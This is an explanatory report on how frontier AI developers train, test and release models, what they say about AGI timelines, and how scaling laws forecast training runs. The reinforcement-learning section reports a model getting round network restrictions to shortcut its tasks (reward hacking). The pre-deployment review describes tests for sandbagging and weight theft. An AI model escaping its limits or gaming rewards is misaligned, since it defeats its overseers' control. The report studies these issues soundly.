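# How frontier AI developers describe their routes to general-purpose AI and how capability forecasts shape release decisions

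## How a frontier model is planned, trained, tested and released

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. These companies say they are working towards general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They build a series of models towards this goal, and they pay for much of each model before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do. They therefore rely on predictions when they decide whether to train, hold back, restrict or release a model.

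Two models from 2026 illustrate the process. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September. Each company published a system card with its model, a document describing how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it applied. Developers write these cards themselves and choose what to leave out. In the training sections, neither company states how much computing power it used or how long training took.

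### Committing the computing power

Developers train models on specialized chips in large data centers, which they have to secure well in advance. A training run is one planned, continuous use of this computing power to train a model, and it costs enough that the company schedules it ahead of time. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its ability to train frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the first half of that year, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, while serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

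The contracts extend much further ahead than any single model. Forlini counts $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and twenty years, and at least $125 billion more for capacity that comes into use between 2028 and 2031. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this money however little computing it ends up needing, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The total has since grown. Anthropic amended its filing on November 10, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September.

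These sums pay for serving customers as well as for training, so nobody can work out the price of one training run from them. They do show how early companies start guessing. A company that signs for capacity in 2030 knows roughly how many chips it will have, but not what models it will be able to build with them or how much customers will pay for those models.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

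Pretraining, the first long phase, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next fragment of a vast body of text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a mix of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, and it removed duplicates and filtered the rest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, states that Astra is not a modification of any earlier model. A developer that starts afresh cannot simply reuse an earlier model's test results.

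Engineers can watch the model's prediction error fall during pretraining, and they can estimate in advance how far it will fall by using fitted formulas called scaling laws. It is much harder to work out what a model with a given error can do in practice. A small improvement in predicting text may or may not bring a new ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through RL to work through a problem at length before answering, to try different strategies and to recognize their own mistakes. RL is now large enough for a developer to schedule as a separate run. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era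 of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was on hold.

A model in RL training often has tools and can act on computer systems, so some of the risk arises before there is a finished product. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, used an older model to summarize them, and had researchers review the summaries. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet and download data that would shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, which would be a few dozen in a sample of this size. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used its access only to complete the task.

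### Testing before the model is finished

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, throughout training and test them along the way. Anthropic also tests a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards and so shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. To reach its final judgment of a model's abilities, the company considers both the release candidates and the trend across earlier snapshots. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) promised to test before, during and after training, and again whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a tenfold gain in efficiency counts the same as ten times the hardware.

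Test results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A model that fails with a careless prompt may pass with a better one, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high score, and testers have to guess how much ability is still hidden. To address this, OpenAI committed to writing tailored prompts and fine-tuning versions of the model for each particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models' abilities (Anthropic, 2026).

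Another problem by 2026 was that models had become too good for the tests. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the most concrete, objectively scored tests, which cannot measure ability beyond their maximum score. Anthropic fell back on performance trends, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on its staff's impressions, which it calls inherently subjective.

### Use inside the company

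Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Employees use new models as coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with access to the company's own systems. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as a snapshot looked ready in tests run during training. It changed this practice with Mythos Preview, after early signs in training pointed to very strong general ability. For the first time, the company held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review.

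During those 24 hours, staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests to see what the model would do, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable goals that conflict with those of its developers. Employees began using the model on February 24, 2026.

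Anthropic found the most worrying behavior only after the review, while monitoring use by its staff. It gives several reasons why the review missed it. Rare behavior appears only across a great many sessions, and the automated auditor had trouble simulating very long ones convincingly. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and the deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the review was worth repeating. Internal use had in effect served as a further test, during which the company's own infrastructure was exposed.

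OpenAI adopted a similar requirement for Astra a few months later. Because of the model's hacking ability, OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for internal use. Astra models therefore had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees in general could use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused work that did not yet comply.

### Review and release

The safety review gathers evidence, which at Anthropic includes automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behavior. The outside groups that test the model include government bodies. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the findings affect the company's published risk assessment. That assessment can also influence whether the company continues training a model, so the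 review is not only a final stage.

Developers can release a model broadly or only to selected partners. Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic chose to give it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The company published the system card on April 7, six weeks after internal use had begun, and noted that its safety policy had not required the restriction. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's framework, but OpenAI released it broadly on September 3 with stronger protections, including monitoring of every external use in which the model operates tools.

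Even at this point, a developer knows only how a model behaved in tests and among its first users. It has to estimate what a much larger public, including some hostile users, will get the model to do. Developers may also revise what they have published. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in September, once to correct scores on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings.

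### Why developers forecast, and what they forecast

Prediction matters because safeguards, like data centers, take a long time to build. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. Thirteen months later, its teams were still developing the misuse protections the policy would require for more dangerous models, including classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time. Anthropic says the accompanying security plan had seventeen parts, ranging from buying employees' hardware to planting fake model weights as bait for thieves. OpenAI found in the summer of 2026 that tighter security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. If a developer waits to begin this work until tests confirm a dangerous ability, the dangerous model will already exist, and employees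 may already be using it.

The word "forecast" has three meanings in this field. One is a forecast of general progress, or how fast AI as a whole will improve over the coming years. Long contracts for computing power are based on such a forecast, at least implicitly, and Anthropic makes one in the Mythos Preview card when it writes that the world "looks on track to proceed rapidly to developing superhuman systems".

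A forecast of a planned run is narrower. It estimates what a particular amount of computing power and data, used in a particular way, will produce some months from now. Developers have found it difficult to make such forecasts for dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that, with its techniques, it could not confidently predict how these abilities would grow over a sixfold increase in scale, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

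A forecast of a dangerous ability estimates when some model will first be able to do a specific harmful thing, such as guide a person with basic training through making a biological weapon. OpenAI said in 2023 that the purpose of such forecasts is to "develop lead times on safety and security measures".

Getting one of these forecasts right does not guarantee getting another right. A company may correctly expect AI to advance quickly and still misjudge its next model. It may also predict that model's error precisely without knowing whether the model can write a working cyberattack. Anthropic reports early signs of general strength in Mythos Preview, but the specific ability that determined how the model was released emerged in testing.

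### The spread of safety frameworks

Developers connect forecasts and tests to decisions through safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do in response to the results. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to applying stronger safeguards.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on December 18, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven companies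 besides Anthropic had one by early 2026. It adds that the frameworks, which began as voluntary policies, have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026. One, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, the day its employees began using Mythos Preview, so the company assessed its most capable model under rules only weeks old. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and it released Astra sixteen days later.

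## What developers say they are building, by what route and by when

Safety frameworks set out what a developer will do about a dangerous model, but they contain little about why the company is building such models or how soon it expects them. Developers discuss these questions in essays by their chief executives, launch announcements, research papers and submissions to governments, all worded much more loosely than the frameworks. One company aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI), another for "powerful AI" or superintelligence, and the meaning of each term can shift from year to year. This makes the predicted dates hard to check, because it is unclear what would count as missing them.

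### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, the chief executive, defined it more loosely in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and gave no date for it. He argued mainly for releasing a series of ever stronger models, so that people and governments have time to adapt and OpenAI can correct its mistakes while they are still small. He also thought that the leading developers might one day need outside review before training a new system, and an agreed limit on how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

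In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He said the company was already aiming beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

In *Three Observations*, a month later, Altman explained why spending ever more might make sense. His rule of thumb is that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two equal steps take a hundred times. But he held that the economic value of each step grows even faster than the resources it requires. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June, he wrote that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that reach new insights would probably follow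 in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the physical world might come in 2027.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most specific dates in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Their goals were an AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is unclear how firmly they meant these dates. Altman called them "plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, whereas The Information described Pachocki as making a "very specific prediction".

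OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and credited years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The company did not officially call the model AGI (Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fortune reports that Brockman linked the start of the "AGI era" to a model's ability to operate a computer the way a person does. That test is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's charter, which would require Astra to outperform people at most paid work.

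Three days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as an AI that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The company kept March 2028 as the date for the full researcher, which is also meant to work under human supervision. Its safety argument has changed since 2023, and it now says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher and could help build defenses against other dangerous systems. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

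### Anthropic

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for staying at the frontier because some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and researchers can test safety methods properly only on such models. A company that wants to do this research therefore has to build them, it reasoned, even though doing so may speed up the AI race. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard making AI safe would be. If it turned out to be close to impossible, the company said, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

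Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and defined "powerful AI" instead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do remotely at a computer and to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, when Anthropic announced its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It cited Amodei's essay for this, although he had given 2026 only as an early possibility.

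Anthropic was more careful with dates in June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, includes a timeline of how the company's work has changed, from writing all code by hand to delegating hours of work to agents. The last stage, in which Claude builds and trains its successors, is dated "20XX?". Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they think is unlikely. AI could take over most development while people still choose the direction, which they think the evidence points to. Or AI could become able to build its own successors without people, which they say is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready.

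Anthropic also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because another would take the lead. Anthropic made the same argument in 2023, but without giving a condition under which it would stop.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the most systematic definition of AGI. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level for general ability. On this scale,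 whether AGI has arrived depends on the level and the tasks, and a claim like Brockman's would have to name both.

Rohin Shah and other safety researchers at the company used the scale in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) to plan for AI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They found it plausible that developers would build such AI by 2030. Their safety argument assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's abilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in. Developers could then test safeguards on one generation of models before building the next. The researchers warn that this does not guarantee much time, because if AI speeds up research, a gradual series of improvements could fit into a few months.

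Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has been more cautious about the route than Altman or Amodei. At Davos in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. He has often said that larger models alone may not be enough and that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed, for example in learning continuously from experience. He also stresses world models, which learn how a physical environment changes when something acts in it. Clark describes DeepMind as the most cautious of the three companies about automating AI research, though it has also written that the "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible" (quoted in Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*).

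### Other developers

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see its systems slowly improve themselves. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant for their own purposes, and promised that Meta would be careful about which models it publishes openly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a narrower goal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants to build systems with limited autonomy that excel at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. In November 2025, he said medical superintelligence could be two to three years away. Elon Musk founded xAI to build an AI that seeks to understand the universe. He has argued that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safe because it would find humanity worth keeping. xAI has relied on very large computing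 clusters and heavily scaled up reinforcement learning.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues, set out to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, in order to protect its research from commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now saw more value in letting people experience powerful AI along the way. He expected AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years, and thought it would take new research, not just more computing power.

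Chinese developers publish fewer statements of this kind. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, concluded that they were not writing the same essays as the American leaders. Their goals are sometimes similar to those of American developers, however. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek publishes its model weights for anyone to use. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point in September 2025 and described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself.

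| Developer | Stated goal | Main route | Date given | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI; an automated AI researcher | Pretraining, RL, agents, automated research | Researcher by March 2028 | Gradual release; AI that also does alignment research |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Scaling, agents, more research by Claude | Late 2026 or early 2027 (stated in 2025); none for RSI | Study risks at the frontier; slow down if others verifiably do |
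| Google DeepMind | AGI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Scaling plus new ideas; world models | Plausible by 2030 | Test safeguards on each generation |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Large-scale computing, self-improvement | None | User control; care over open release |
| Microsoft | "Humanist" superintelligence | Systems for particular fields | Medicine by about 2028 | Limits on scope and autonomy |
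| xAI | AI that understands the universe | Very large clusters, RL | End of 2025 (missed) | Truth-seeking |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | New learning methods | 5 to 20 years from 2025 | Originally, no product until the end |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Open models | 2, 5 or 10 years from 2024 | Little published |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | Agents, then self-improvement | None | Little published |

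### How AI could speed up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic now put most weight on a route in which AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. In June 2025, Altman called the early signs a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. A company trains a model that is good at programming and uses many copies of it to write training code, run experiments and analyze the results. Its researchers then find improvements sooner, so the next model is better than it would otherwise have been by then. That model can take over harder parts of the research, and the cycle repeats. The cycle speeds up if the research effort added by new models grows faster than the effort needed to find further improvements, which rises as the easy ones run out.

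In his newsletter in May 2026, Clark used public evidence to estimate a probability of at least 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a second figure of 30% by 2027. Clark did not expect this to happen in 2026, but he thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two.

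Clark argues that AI research is mostly hard but routine engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make part of it larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Brilliant ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, so an AI that never had one could still advance the field, if more slowly. As evidence, Clark cites benchmarks on which AI had improved quickly at parts of this work. In one, an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, AI agents had to give small language models the further training that makes them useful. The resulting models scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human experts.

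Anthropic's internal evidence is stronger because it comes from real work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the median researcher in a staff survey estimated about a fourfold increase in output. On a fixed task, making a small model's training code run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup.

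In an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, researchers compared how well people and Claude agents could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full potential. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment shows that AI can search effectively for solutions once someone has turned a research question into a score.

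OpenAI published similar figures in September. In mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher's daily agent use would have cost a customer more than $600. These figures mostly measure how much AI the company uses, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is uncertain how they relate to research progress.

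### What limits the loop

The slow parts of a project limit how much speeding up the rest can help, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 90% of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The project then takes 0.10 + 0.90/10 = 0.19 of its former time, so it runs about five times as fast. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project could never go more than ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, with so much new code that reviewing it became a bottleneck.

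Computing power is a harder constraint to overcome. AI can propose thousands of experiments, but each needs chips, and large ones need many. OpenAI reports that its researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown considerably, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. Anthropic expects that if AI took over the whole process, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and the discovery of better ways to use it. The long contracts for data centers would then matter even more, because a company could not make up for a lack of chips by hiring more researchers.

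The other limit is research judgment, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the answer from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to be better 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic says the sample favors the models because it contains only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The gain between models is evidence of improvement, but it falls far short of showing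 that AI can direct a research program.

OpenAI's data are consistent with this. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what its agents write, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Clark and Favaro suspect that judgment may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Nobody has shown this, and Clark and Favaro admit that today's training methods may not be able to produce judgment.

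The loop raises both the hope that AI will do safety research and the fear that it will pass hidden faults to its successors. Clark gives a simple calculation in which an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each model trains the next. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Real errors would not multiply so neatly, and developers could correct some of them between generations, but they would first have to notice them in systems that people understood less and less.

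### How the dated claims turned out

Several prominent predictions missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five by early September 2026 and marked only one as correct. The misses included Altman's expectation that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. However, the site picks the most publicized predictions, and a verdict of "missed" does not show by how much. Amodei's prediction came roughly true at his own company, but well behind schedule. He had said in March 2025 that it would take three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into production at Anthropic, and the company's leaders put the figure at 90% or more counting scripts and experiments.

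This pattern seems to be common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. Almost everyone else, including the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics, had expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Altman's forecast that systems would reach new insights in 2026 has held up much better than his forecast about the workforce.

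OpenAI says it met its September 2026 goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. The objection is fair, and "intern-level" could mean many things. But OpenAI's definition is fairly modest, and its figures on growing use and success rates fit that definition. The March 2028 goal will be harder to judge unless OpenAI first says what an automated researcher must be able to do alone.

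The period in which Anthropic expects powerful AI has begun. By December 2026, AI had met parts of Amodei's definition, most clearly in mathematics, where it has solved hundreds of open problems. Whether it has met the other parts is less certain. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and a model that often needs direction on a day's work cannot yet do the weeks of independent research that Amodei described.

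### Outside forecasts in November 2026

Independent forecasters now expect the decisive step as soon as the developers do, or sooner. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

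The group has revised its forecasts several times. Over 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman programmer slipped to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group reported only slightly shorter timelines (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

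The November change came mainly from one report, in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, an acceleration of that size by then had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the trend, and most gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland's group also published in a hurry and could not firmly explain why its earlier model had been wrong.

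Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were overreacting. These dates refer to different events. OpenAI's AI researcher for 2028 would work under human supervision, Clark's forecast requires that no humans be involved, and the AI Futures Project defines its milestone by what a company would choose to give up.

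Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a more limited check by comparing forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasts a year ahead can be accurate when there is a clear measure, but these were furthest off on hacking, which developers treat as a dangerous ability.

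Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs sooner but trials still take years, so someone has to reform how testing works. They criticize company leaders for predicting a century of progress within a few years while often ignoring such obstacles. This criticism fits some of the slogans better than the essays behind them. Amodei discussed slow experiments and human institutions at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that even self-improving AI cannot learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades.

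The three authors also dispute the evidence for the feedback loop. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can easily check, where AI has advanced very fast, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal. The three authors and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether the skills AI gains on checkable tasks will carry over to choosing good research questions, or whether that will remain slow, human work for years. If the skills carry over, laboratories could automate their research long before hospitals, courts or schools change much, and both sides would be partly right.

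### Whether the companies' interests distort their statements

Developers gain from making their technology seem both close and momentous. OpenAI announced its research goals on the day it finished becoming a public benefit corporation (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*), alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement while it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). It also planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the following months (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*).

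Developers can benefit from warning about AI as well as from making promises about it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) sees a narrative in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe. If governments accept this narrative, they may give these companies money, influence and rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Developers' use of the term AGI can also look convenient. Altman called it "not a super useful term" earlier in 2026, but Gizmodo noted that OpenAI returned to it when it had a new model to launch.

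However, a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk have self-serving reasons for calling to slow AI down, but they think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A company that describes its product as a threat also invites restrictions. About a week after Anthropic's June report, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. There is no evidence that the report caused the order, but the order shows that governments can act against a developer on grounds of danger.

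The companies' enormous contracts for computing power are weaker evidence of sincerity than they may appear, because although they suggest that executives believe their own forecasts, they also give those executives a reason to keep investors believing them. The companies' track record is a better guide. Todd's comparison suggests that a reader who had believed the companies and allowed for some delay would have done better than one who dismissed their claims as hype. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about November, arguing that METR's findings should not have surprised anyone who had taken seriously what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying about their own progress.

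That reply works best for claims that outsiders can check. METR could examine Anthropic's rate of progress, and anyone can compare a benchmark score with a forecast. Claims about "AGI" can't be checked this way as long as executives can choose the definition at a launch event. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt about its 2028 goal by specifying in advance which research tasks the system must complete without help and letting an outside group run the test.

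## Predicting what a planned training run will produce

Altman's rule of thumb that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it loosely describes a relationship that engineers can measure. Before a large pretraining run, they train a series of much smaller models in the same way, fit a curve to their errors, and extend the curve to the size of the planned run. This method predicts the large model's error very well and its test scores less reliably. Developers have had the least success predicting the abilities that worry them most.

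### The scaling law

Engineers call a model's prediction error its loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

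When engineers train models of different sizes by the same method, the final loss usually follows a simple formula:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the computing power used in the run, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and L(C) is the loss at the end of the run. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computing power because a sentence can continue in many ways and nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. Its overall size depends on a, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

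Suppose the reducible loss is 1.0 for the smallest run and falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in computing power, which corresponds to a b of about 0.097. A run ten times larger has 0.8 left, and a run a hundred times larger has 0.64. A run a million times larger takes six tenfold steps, which leaves 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Small errors in the fit also compound with each step. If the true decline is 18% per step, 0.82^6, or about 0.30, remains, which is about 16% more than the forecast.

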